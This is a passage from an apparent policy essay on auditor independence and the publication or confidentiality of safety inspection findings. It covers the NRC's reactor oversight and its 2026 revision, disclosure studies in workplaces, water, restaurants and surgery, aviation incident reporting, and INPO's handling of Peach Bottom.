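The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed several terms of the inequality. It raised both d and L by setting up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. It lowered V by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years, which reduces the client's value to that partner but not to the firm. Three former chairmen of the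 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, supported making companies change audit firms as well, but Congress did not require it.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor. The act moved the choice from the managers whose figures the auditor checks to a committee of independent directors, which lowers r only if the directors want to hear bad news. The oversight board's inspectors do a similar job to the engineering colleges in Gujarat, but their cases can take years to become public. The law keeps the board's investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant has said that firms try to "slow roll" them for this reason, according to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

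How much Sarbanes-Oxley improved audits is hard to measure, because it applied to every listed company at once, leaving no comparison group. Andersen had also just lost its clients and collapsed, which would have frightened other auditors even without a new law. For credit rating agencies, the act required only a report to Congress. Six years later, the agencies still had a financial incentive to please the banks that paid them, and they were supervised much less than auditors.

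### What makes private inspectors lenient

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply multinational companies. One large auditing firm carried out all the audits, in 66 countries. The factory paid for some audits, and the company buying its goods paid for others.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid (about 5.9 versus 6.5), after adjusting for other differences, including lasting ones between factories. They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone from the previous audit. Better-trained teams reported more violations; seven extra training courses were associated with about one more violation per audit. All-male teams reported fewer than mixed or all-female teams.

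Nobody re-inspected these factories, so the longer lists may not have been more accurate. The effect of payment was much smaller than that of the Gujarat package, although the two studies measured different things. This fits the idea that who pays the auditor matters less than whether the client can choose the auditor and how likely someone is to check the auditor's work.

A count of 5.9 reported violations can still leave out the most important one. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan a few weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them.

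Short and Toffel's wider review, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, concludes that private inspectors are more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services, face more competitors, are paid directly by the client, or have less training. Most of these findings fit the inequality. More competitors make it easier for a client to leave, and selling other services makes the client worth more to the auditor. Training matters for a different reason, because it helps auditors notice the problems they are supposed to report.

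### The case for client payment

Reputation gives auditors some reason to be strict even when the client pays. Defenders of client payment argue that a lenient auditor will ruin her own business because nobody will trust her reports, and Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Reputation works best when the client has to convince a sceptical reader, such as a lender who can refuse the loan, and works badly when the client only wants the cheapest certificate that meets a legal requirement. Andersen was famous, but its reputation would suffer only if someone discovered the problem, whereas Enron could drop Andersen as soon as it was dissatisfied.

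Competition among auditors can keep prices down and discourage slow work, but a client who wants a favourable report will use it to find an auditor who will write one. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one honestly.

A better argument for letting the company choose is that it often knows which auditors understand its technology, while a random draw may send one who doesn't. A regulator can avoid the worst mismatches by drawing only from auditors qualified for that kind of plant, but this requires enough of them. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers needed. In a field with few qualified auditors, most of them may already have worked for the company.

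Companies can also hire an auditor quickly, while a regulator might take months to assign one. The delay could be expensive if a product cannot go on sale until the audit is finished. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would also reduce delays. The regulator could appoint an auditor for, say, four years, bar the company from dismissing her during that time, and then replace her. She might grow too friendly with the staff, but returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations, so the effect is probably modest, at least in factory inspections.

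### What a common fund leaves unsolved

Several reformers want the state to assign auditors or a common fund to pay them, including auditors of AI companies. The US audit oversight board already has a common fund, financed mostly by a levy on listed companies and brokers, but the fund pays for inspecting auditors rather than for audits.

The levy is compulsory, but the SEC approves both its size and the board's budget every year. In January 2026 it cut the budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the levy by 18.4% (Newsfile, 2026, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the levy a tax and warned against excessive burdens on business. The board's new head, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects (Newsfile, 2026, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*). By June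 he was planning to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Some of these changes may be sensible savings, and Logothetis retired from EY in 2019. The SEC is also setting up its own group to investigate auditors, despite an 18% cut in its own staff (Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*). Still, if the board inspects less, d falls for every auditor in the country at once. Although the industry cannot refuse to pay, it can still lobby for a lower fee.

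If government ministers want an industry to grow and can choose who gets the next audit, auditors have the same reason to please them as auditors chosen by a company have to please the company. Assigning auditors at random from a fixed list would prevent this, as long as ministers cannot easily remove people from the list.

A flat fee doesn't guarantee effort either, because an auditor who does very little earns the same as one who works hard. Somebody still has to check the work, and the checkers can become corrupt too. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges that did the checking might have begun to collude with the auditors if the study had run longer than two years.

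The regulator also has to act on what it learns. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. When auditors began reporting more honestly, the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those that expected severe penalties.

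## What changes when findings are published

When a regulator publishes a finding, other people can act on it even if the regulator does nothing. Suppose an inspector reports that a safety valve at a chemical plant has rusted shut. Publishing the report could improve safety in several ways, but each has its own conditions:

- Customers, lenders and insurers may charge the company more or go elsewhere. They need a way to compare this plant with others, and an alternative to it.
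- Managers of similar plants may check their own valves, either to prevent an accident or to avoid the same embarrassment. They have to hear about the report, and it must describe the fault in enough detail for them to look for it.
- An injured worker can use the report in court, and a legislator can ask why earlier inspections missed the valve. Both need dated records that nobody can quietly rewrite.
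- An outside engineer may notice that the inspector has misjudged the cause. She needs the measurements and the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and someone at the regulator has to read her letter.
- Published reasons can help the regulator resist a minister who wants the plant reopened, but only if they are the engineers' real ones and a weak explanation would embarrass somebody.

A lender would like a single grade for each plant, while an engineer would prefer detailed measurements. The NRC publishes both grades and detailed reports for American reactors.

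### How the NRC grades a finding

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that people saw the previous system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. The new process divides safety into seven "cornerstones": preventing upsets that could start an accident, keeping emergency systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, preparing for emergencies, protecting workers from radiation, protecting the public from it, and guarding the plant against attack.

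The NRC judges each cornerstone by performance indicators and inspection findings. The indicators are numbers that the owner reports. For example, more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation turn one indicator from green to white. A finding gets its colour as follows:

1. An inspector notices that the owner has failed to meet a requirement or standard, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented this.
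2. The inspector decides whether the failure is minor. The owner must correct a minor failure, but the NRC normally leaves it out of the public report.
3. If it is more than minor, the inspector works through a set of questions for the relevant cornerstone. Most failures come out as Green, meaning very low safety significance.
4. If the answers suggest a greater risk, specialists estimate how much the failure raised the chance of core damage.
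5. The NRC tells the owner the colour it has in mind, considers the owner's reply, and publishes its final decision.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The owner fixes the problem, and routine inspection continues |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection, with more senior NRC managers involved |
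| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A long inspection of how the whole plant is run |

These thresholds apply to findings about reactor accidents. The NRC has other rules for matters such as radiation doses and emergency plans.

A 2025 NRC inspection report on the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania contains a typical Green finding. The owner had not shown that it was controlling the condition of the system that collects radioactive liquid waste. The entry lists the cornerstone, the colour, the regulation and the underlying weakness, which was in how staff identified problems. White findings are much rarer. NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* describes one at a South Carolina plant, where the owner had not properly planned and carried out maintenance on part of an emergency water pump.

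The NRC then enters each reactor's colours in a grid called the Action Matrix. Reactors in the first column get routine inspection, and the NRC does not allow those in the fifth to operate. For 2025 it placed 90 of the 95 reactors in the first column and five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

Anyone can see in advance what a White or Yellow finding will lead to, which gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) some protection from pressure. A manager who wants to spare an owner an extra inspection has to defend a lower estimate of the risk in a document that outsiders can read. Security is an exception, because the NRC's annual public report combines the results of its security inspections.

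Inspectors have discretion over whether a failure is minor. The NRC's four regional offices used to report very different numbers of Green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013. Headquarters issued new guidance and trained inspectors in 2015. Over the next five years, the number of Green findings that inspectors identified themselves fell much more sharply than the number revealed by equipment failures. This was probably because inspectors were writing up fewer of the problems they saw, rather than because the plants had improved that much. The pandemic also kept inspectors away from plants in 2020.

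### The 2026 revision

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear power, required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on owners. The commissioners made the main changes in two votes.

In January 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided that a White finding will no longer count in the Action Matrix if the reactor's owner identified the problem, although inspectors will still check the repair (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). Several White findings together will also no longer move a reactor from the matrix's second column to the third. The first change gives owners a reason to look hard for their own faults, but also a reason to claim they found a fault just before the inspector did, and the commissioners told staff to define "licensee-identified" clearly.

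In March the commissioners approved a cut of about 38% in routine inspection. Staff had proposed reducing it from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year at a typical site. The commissioners changed some details in a second NRC *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum. They kept a separate team inspection of how owners find and fix their own problems, which staff had wanted to fold into other work, but reduced the new engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years. They also referred to the agency's resources shifting "from oversight to licensing."

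The same vote raised the threshold for a Green finding. A failure now generally has to have had some "actual impact" before the NRC documents it. A maintenance error is more than minor if it shuts down the reactor, but minor if it could only have done so later. A problem with an emergency pump is more than minor only if the pump was unavailable or unable to do its job. A reduced safety margin is not enough. The new criteria were in the NRC's inspection manual by June, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors had already received wider permission in 2025 to use a shortened process for questions of very low significance where the plant's legal obligations are ambiguous, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

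Staff supported the changes with 25 years of data. The number of events each year that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage had fallen by about 60%. Since 2020, unplanned shutdowns had occurred at roughly half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings above Green per year had been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, although part of that drop came from a change in the security thresholds. The new test should also be more consistent, because inspectors will agree more easily on whether a pump worked than on whether a fault might have become serious.

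The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* emphasises that owners must still correct every violation. But other owners cannot learn from a fault that never appears in a report. The clogged filters and slow leakage at Davis-Besse were mostly signs of a problem that had not yet disabled anything. And since nearly every reactor is in the top column, outsiders rely mostly on Green findings to tell one plant from another.

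The data also come from years of fuller inspection, so they cannot show that plants will perform as well with less inspection. In a vote published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one commissioner attributes some of the lower risk to equipment that plants added after Fukushima, which will stay in place but which someone still has to check.

The NRC published its own staff's list of drawbacks, which critics in Congress can now quote. The staff warned that inspectors might miss hidden faults, that the NRC might be slower to notice a plant getting worse, and that fewer documented findings could reduce outsiders' confidence in its rigour.

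Staff plan to review the effects by December 2028, and the commissioners said they could readjust the programme if safety declined significantly. The number of Green findings will be little use for that review, because it will fall whether or not plants get safer. The reviewers will have to rely on shutdowns, near-accidents and the remaining indicators, some of which may also change. At a public meeting in November 2025, the industry's trade association raised the possibility of revising two indicators, and NRC staff said this would be among their next projects (Benney, 2025, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bimonthly Public Meeting*). If the NRC changes its inspections, its threshold for findings and its indicators within a few years, it will be hard to compare 2028 with 2024.

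### Staff who disagree

NRC employees have two formal ways to object to a decision. They can decline to concur with a document that is still under review, or file a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has taken a position. Under an NRC (2023) directive, a panel of knowledgeable colleagues examines a differing opinion, a senior manager decides and gives reasons, and the employee can appeal. The agency archives the file and reviews it for possible release. Its weekly report summarises only opinions that are already public.

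Someone formally objected to the new threshold for Green findings in the 2026 revision. The NRC released the staff's paper but withheld the enclosure containing the objection and management's answer. The sign-off sheet shows that the Midwest regional office did not concur. Readers can therefore tell that people who run inspections disagreed, but not whether they had a good argument. Confidentiality may encourage some employees to speak up, but the NRC could have summarised the technical reasons without naming anyone.

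In March 2026 the NRC also shortened the process. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency used to take 59 working days to handle a non-concurrence and now aims for 11 to 15. For differing opinions, it cut its target from 135 working days, which it often missed, to between 11 and 21. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety, and reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish a review. Staff must also try informal discussion and their managers' open-door policy before they object formally.

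Mike King, the NRC's senior staff official, said that many objections are "not all that safety significant" and that two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. A quick answer helps if it comes before the agency has committed itself. But employees use the process only about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions, so the total delay was probably small. Three or four weeks is also very little time for a panel to check a disputed calculation, such as how fast a crack grows. The better test is whether objections still change decisions, and outsiders can judge that only if the NRC releases the objections. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Murray and Kaptur also ask for management's response to each objection.

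### European practice

European nuclear regulators rely more on letters and reports than on grades. ENSREG's *Transparency*, a web page by the group of EU national regulators, lists review findings, incident investigations and inspection follow-up letters as examples of what these regulators publish. France's regulator publishes on its website the letters it sends to operators after inspections. Spain is an exception and uses a colour-coded system modelled on the American one.

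A regulator can explain a fault better in a letter than with a colour rating, but a resident has to read many letters to find out whether her local plant is worse than average. Comparing plants in different countries is harder still.

Freedom of information laws also let people request documents that a regulator has not published. The regulator must release certain documents, with passages removed to protect national security or personal privacy. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, supports public access to information and participation in decisions.

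Many European nuclear sites also have a local committee, which ENSREG describes as a permanent forum where local representatives, civil society organisations and interest groups discuss the plant's safety and openness. French law requires one at each major nuclear site. The committees cannot overrule the regulator, and ENSREG notes that formal consultations are typically non-binding too. But the committees give a few people near each plant a reason to read the reports and somewhere to ask about them.

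The United States holds public meetings, but few members of the public attend the technical ones. Benney's attendance list for the November 2025 meeting on the inspection changes includes well over 200 people, nearly all from the NRC or the industry. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and a representative of Oregon were among the few exceptions.

### Evidence from workplaces, water, restaurants and surgery

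Nobody has run an experiment on publishing nuclear inspection reports. The best evidence comes from more ordinary hazards.

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in much of the United States, set a cutoff for publicizing penalties. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA would normally send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press. It did not announce the cutoff. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) could compare what happened nearby after penalties just above and just below the cutoff.

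*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that a press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at others in the same industry within five kilometres, or about 1.7 fewer each. Inspections triggered by serious accidents also became less common, so the neighbours had not just got better at passing inspections. Local news coverage strengthened the effect.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave the figure as "at least 40," so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The improvement occurred only where trade unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union. Johnson's explanation is that workers with more bargaining power can use bad news to demand safer conditions.

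A 1996 federal law required American water suppliers to report their violations to customers every year. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. The larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. For severe health violations, the study estimated a reduction of 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

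Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise nationally. They matched suppliers that had to publish reports with similar small suppliers that only had to provide them on request, and compared how violations changed in each group. Publication reduced health-related violations by about a third, and the effect lasted at least four years. Mailing reports to homes or putting them online made little reliable difference beyond printing them in a newspaper.

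It is unclear why water suppliers responded. Nearly all of them are local monopolies, so customers could not leave. The effect did not vary with customers' income or politics, though one might expect it to be bigger in richer or more politically active places if public anger had been the cause. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned something about their own systems by measuring and reporting the violations. If so, a confidential report might have had some of the same benefit.

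Some of the reported improvement may also not be real. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some suppliers timed or chose their samples to avoid recording a violation. Checking for this nationally would have meant going through paper files for over 46,000 suppliers. Suppliers could also game the figures by adding more disinfectant, which kills more bacteria but creates chemicals that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues tested for this and found no sign that suppliers had swapped bacteria violations for chemical ones.

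For many years, restaurant hygiene grades were the best-known success of publishing inspection results. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene scores rose, diners began to respond to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

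*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the hospital figures with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. It fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Diners may still have cared about the grades, but there is no longer good evidence that the grades reduced hospital admissions.

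Publication seems to have done harm in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that such adjustments miss, and can protect their records by declining to operate on such patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere. It included everyone admitted with a heart attack, as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons can choose which patients to operate on. Operations shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but overall costs rose and results got worse, especially for the sickest. The published death rates alone could have made this look like progress.

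### When publication helps and when it backfires

Measures most need to be comparable when readers use them to choose between companies. The surgeons' death rates were not comparable, though they appeared to be, because their patients differed. Reactors' colour ratings have a milder version of this problem, since one inspector might write up a fault that another would not. The NRC's new threshold should make Green findings more comparable but less informative.

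For publication to improve safety, readers must also be able to act on the findings. Workers in strongly unionised areas could do so, and their employers improved. Someone who lives beside a reactor cannot easily buy electricity from a different one or move house because of a White finding. The people best placed to act on nuclear findings are probably other operators, investors, legislators and the officials who set electricity prices, and most of them need more information than a colour rating gives. Operators also learn from one another through peer reviews that are kept secret.

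Gaming is easiest when the company that produces a measure is also the one harmed by a bad result. A water supplier, for example, chooses where and when to sample. A reactor operator has a small reason to hesitate over a necessary shutdown if one more unplanned shutdown will turn an indicator white. Independent inspection reduces this risk by covering what the indicators miss, which is another reason to be careful about cutting inspection hours and relying more on owners' data.

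These studies counted violations, injuries, illnesses and deaths that happen often enough to compare from year to year. None measured catastrophic accidents. A company can do well on the measures they used while the risk of a catastrophe grows. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, visiting managers congratulated its crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day. If a regulator had published only injury rates, the rig would have looked like one of the safest in the Gulf.

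For rare disasters, the case for publication therefore depends less on shaming companies than on getting technical warnings to people who can use them. The operators at Three Mile Island would have learned very little about earlier malfunctions at other reactors from a public grade for each plant. A detailed account of how the valve had stuck and misled operators elsewhere might have helped, if someone had the job of reading such accounts and passing them on.

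## Why some findings are kept confidential

After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to collect and share warnings about malfunctions and to inspect one another's plants. It has kept nearly all of its reports secret, and its members think this is part of why it works.

People who defend secrecy about safety mostly give four reasons:

- People report more of their own mistakes when nobody can punish or shame them for it.
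- Colleagues from other companies criticise more frankly in private.
- Details of a weakness can help someone who wants to attack the plant.
- Companies are entitled to protect designs and methods that a competitor could copy.

Even when these reasons are good, they seldom justify keeping a whole report confidential. Suppose an inspector finds that an emergency pump would not have started because a technician fitted a seal backwards. Her report contains the technician's name, the supporting data and the finding itself.

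| Reason for secrecy | Name of the source | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report more | Yes | Only what identifies someone | Seldom |
| Peers speak frankly | Yes | Yes, especially opinions of managers | Sometimes, if it grades a named plant |
| Attackers could use it | No | Yes | Until the owner repairs the fault |
| Competitors could copy it | No | Yes | Seldom |

### Attackers and competitors

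Some findings are kept confidential because they contain details that would help a saboteur, such as a drawing of where one cable feeds both emergency pumps. Saying only that the pumps share a weakness would help a saboteur less, and not at all once the owner has given each pump its own cable. People who find flaws in software often tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, which gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to do it quickly. The case for lasting secrecy is stronger when a weakness, such as a wall too thin to stop an airliner, has no practical repair.

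In a law journal article on nuclear information, Barkas argues that restricting information does not make plants less vulnerable to terrorists, and that informed citizens can demand repairs instead of cover-ups. This argument seems too sweeping in the case of the cable drawing, but it is a fair complaint against a regulator that hides a weakness and then does nothing about it.

Trade secrets mostly concern data too. A competitor might profit from Boeing's flight control software, but not from the finding that the software relied on a single sensor. But outsiders sometimes need the data to check the finding. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, points out that companies' files can reveal health and safety risks and whether an agency is doing its job. For example, a passengers' group sued for documents that Boeing had given the FAA to get the 737 MAX back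 into service, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let the FAA withhold them. AI laws also commonly let developers redact published documents to protect security and trade secrets.

### How aviation divides the work

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. The crew reported it through United's confidential reporting scheme, and the airline warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

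The FAA then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots had an obvious reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish anyone, began to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant writes to NASA about something that went wrong.
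2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone her for details.
3. They remove her name and anything else that could identify her, and alert the FAA to any urgent hazard.
4. They put many of the reports in a database that anyone can search.

FAA rules forbid the agency's staff to use these reports to punish people, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Reporting a mistake can also protect a pilot if the FAA discovers it in some other way. The agency normally won't fine or suspend her if she reported within ten days, the mistake was unintentional, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the past five years.

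People send NASA roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. This number does not show how much anonymity alone achieves, because some people probably report for the reward and not because they trust NASA with their names. It also does not show how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report. The scheme withholds only the reporter's name, so anyone can read what went wrong.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the treaty that governs civil aviation. The purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators must not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Their report may include only the parts of these records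 that bear on the accident.

The country that investigates an accident must still publish its final report, within a year if possible. If it takes longer, it should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. In the United States, Congress forbids the NTSB to release the audio of a cockpit recording, but the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts.

No international body can force countries to follow Annex 13, and the airlines' trade association has complained that many final reports are published late or not at all. When a country does comply, the public loses little if the cockpit recording is kept secret, because the investigators still have to explain the accident in their report.

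### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended in 1979 that the nuclear industry "set and police its own standards of excellence," in addition to strict rules from the NRC. Two months later the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit whose board consists mainly of chief executives of the companies it inspects.

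The fullest official description of INPO's inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered whether oil companies should copy them. At that time INPO inspected each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up their conclusions and reviewing them with INPO's president.

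INPO could hire good people because it matched industry salaries, which public regulators usually cannot do. Its member companies paid for this in proportion to the number of reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget was $99 million.

INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of the grades were 1s, and 10% to 15% were 3s or 4s. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year its president took the chief executives of all 26 companies into a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. At the dinner for the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

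Sites with better INPO grades also paid lower premiums for accident cleanup insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to carry this insurance for each site, with cover of at least $1.06 billion when it described the rule, and only the industry's own mutual insurer offered it. An owner who left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the owner's cover. Membership was officially voluntary, but the federal insurance requirement made it very hard to refuse.

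INPO shared some of what it learned, but almost none of it with the public. It posted useful lessons on a private website for the industry after removing the plant's name. It also met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

Much of INPO's reputation for toughness comes from its inspections of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's inspectors repeatedly reported serious problems there, their concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down in 1987, and their criticism eventually led to several top executives losing their jobs.

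Documents from the time do not support the middle part of this story. The most revealing is a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a member of the company's board in January 1988. Austin, a Philadelphia Electric executive, sent the NRC a copy (Austin 1988). The filing mark on that copy refers to a 1989 freedom of information request, which is presumably how the letter became public.

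Pate's chronology begins in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors found declining performance and told the chief executive that they were worried about supervision and accountability. A year later they returned ahead of schedule, found standards "unacceptably low," and put the plant in category 5. The executives reacted defensively. After another early inspection in October 1986, INPO saw some improvement and raised the plant to category 4.

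On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room, according to NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). The NRC ordered the plant to shut down a week later. According to Pate's letter, the information came from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. They went to the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without result.

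INPO had correctly identified weak management at Peach Bottom more than two years before the plant was shut down. But it reported this to the managers responsible, who could ignore it. The oil spill commission describes an INPO grade of 5 as one that triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom got a 5 in December 1985 and was still operating 15 months later. The insurer should have known too, since the company had instructed INPO in 1984 to send the insurer every evaluation.

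INPO also seems to have missed the sleeping. The Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that it had gone on for at least five months, so it probably started around the time INPO raised the grade. The company did not tell INPO until May 1987 that nearly all the control room operators were under suspicion.

The NRC's own, more public methods had not worked much better. It had criticised the managers in a 1986 assessment and fined the company $200,000 that June for a series of operators' errors, which it linked to general complacency. Its chairman then met the chief executive privately in November. None of these steps changed conduct in the control room before the engineers spoke up.

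After the shutdown, INPO had more influence. In August 1987, Pate told a board committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that improvements probably wouldn't last without fundamental changes at headquarters. In December, the company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation, but Pate insisted. The file included allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators played video games on its computers and had rubber band fights.

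Pate then asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the chairman of the NRC. So INPO pressed hardest for change by informing more people, at a time when the NRC was already keeping the plant closed. The NRC later fined the company a record $1.25 million and proposed fines for 33 operators (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The reactors restarted in May and December 1989 (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

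### Critical Mass v. NRC

In 1984 a consumer organisation, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for a set of INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports analysed significant events at nuclear plants, partly from candid interviews with employees, and did not grade the plants. INPO had given them to the NRC on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's permission. The NRC refused the request under an exemption for confidential commercial information.

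The dispute over whether the government could withhold the reports was in the courts for eight years. At the time, the government could withhold information from a company if disclosure would probably make such information harder to obtain in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In 1987 an appeals court wanted detailed evidence of how publication would impair the supply of reports, so the case became an unusual test of the argument that secrecy makes reports more candid.

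INPO and the NRC submitted many statements from experienced nuclear staff. They argued that the reports were valuable because people reflected on their own and their colleagues' errors, and that publication would make those people guarded. INPO also said that if its reports were published, it would stop giving them to the NRC voluntarily and would resist any attempt to compel it to share them.

Critical Mass answered with three points:

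- Plant owners already had to send the NRC public reports of accidents and malfunctions. These often revealed human errors, and INPO and the NRC accepted that they were truthful as far as they went.
- An employee has more to fear from his boss than from the public, and INPO's reports did not hide him from his boss.
- The NRC could demand the reports, and it controlled the licences of everyone involved.

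In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, Jackson (1990) ruled that the NRC could keep INPO's reports confidential. He thought no amount of evidence could settle in advance whether publication would make people less frank. He ruled for the NRC because both it and INPO believed that it would, and if INPO stopped cooperating, the NRC would have to fight for information it now received freely. INPO had also assured him that its reports never led to discipline. If that is true, the promise not to punish may have done more for candour than keeping the reports from the public.

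In August 1992 the full appeals court ruled seven to four that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public (Buckley's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992)). This made the question of candour legally irrelevant for such information. The court kept the old test only for information that companies have to provide (Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992)). Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent.

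The ruling has a reasonable purpose, since a regulator that cannot promise confidentiality may lose access to information it has no power to demand. But it makes public access depend on whether the supplier usually keeps such information private, even if publication would do no harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court extended much the same approach to information that companies must provide. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader*, companies no longer have to show substantial competitive harm. An AI developer that voluntarily gives unpublished test results to CAISI could probably rely on these rulings to keep the results from the public.

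### Rees and the critics

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of INPO, explains why nuclear executives who compete for investors and staff accept criticism from one another. Before Three Mile Island, each nuclear company operated in isolation. The accident taught them that a meltdown at the worst plant could ruin all of them, so each had a selfish reason to improve the others. Rees called the result "communitarian regulation," in which members of an industry hold one another to shared standards.

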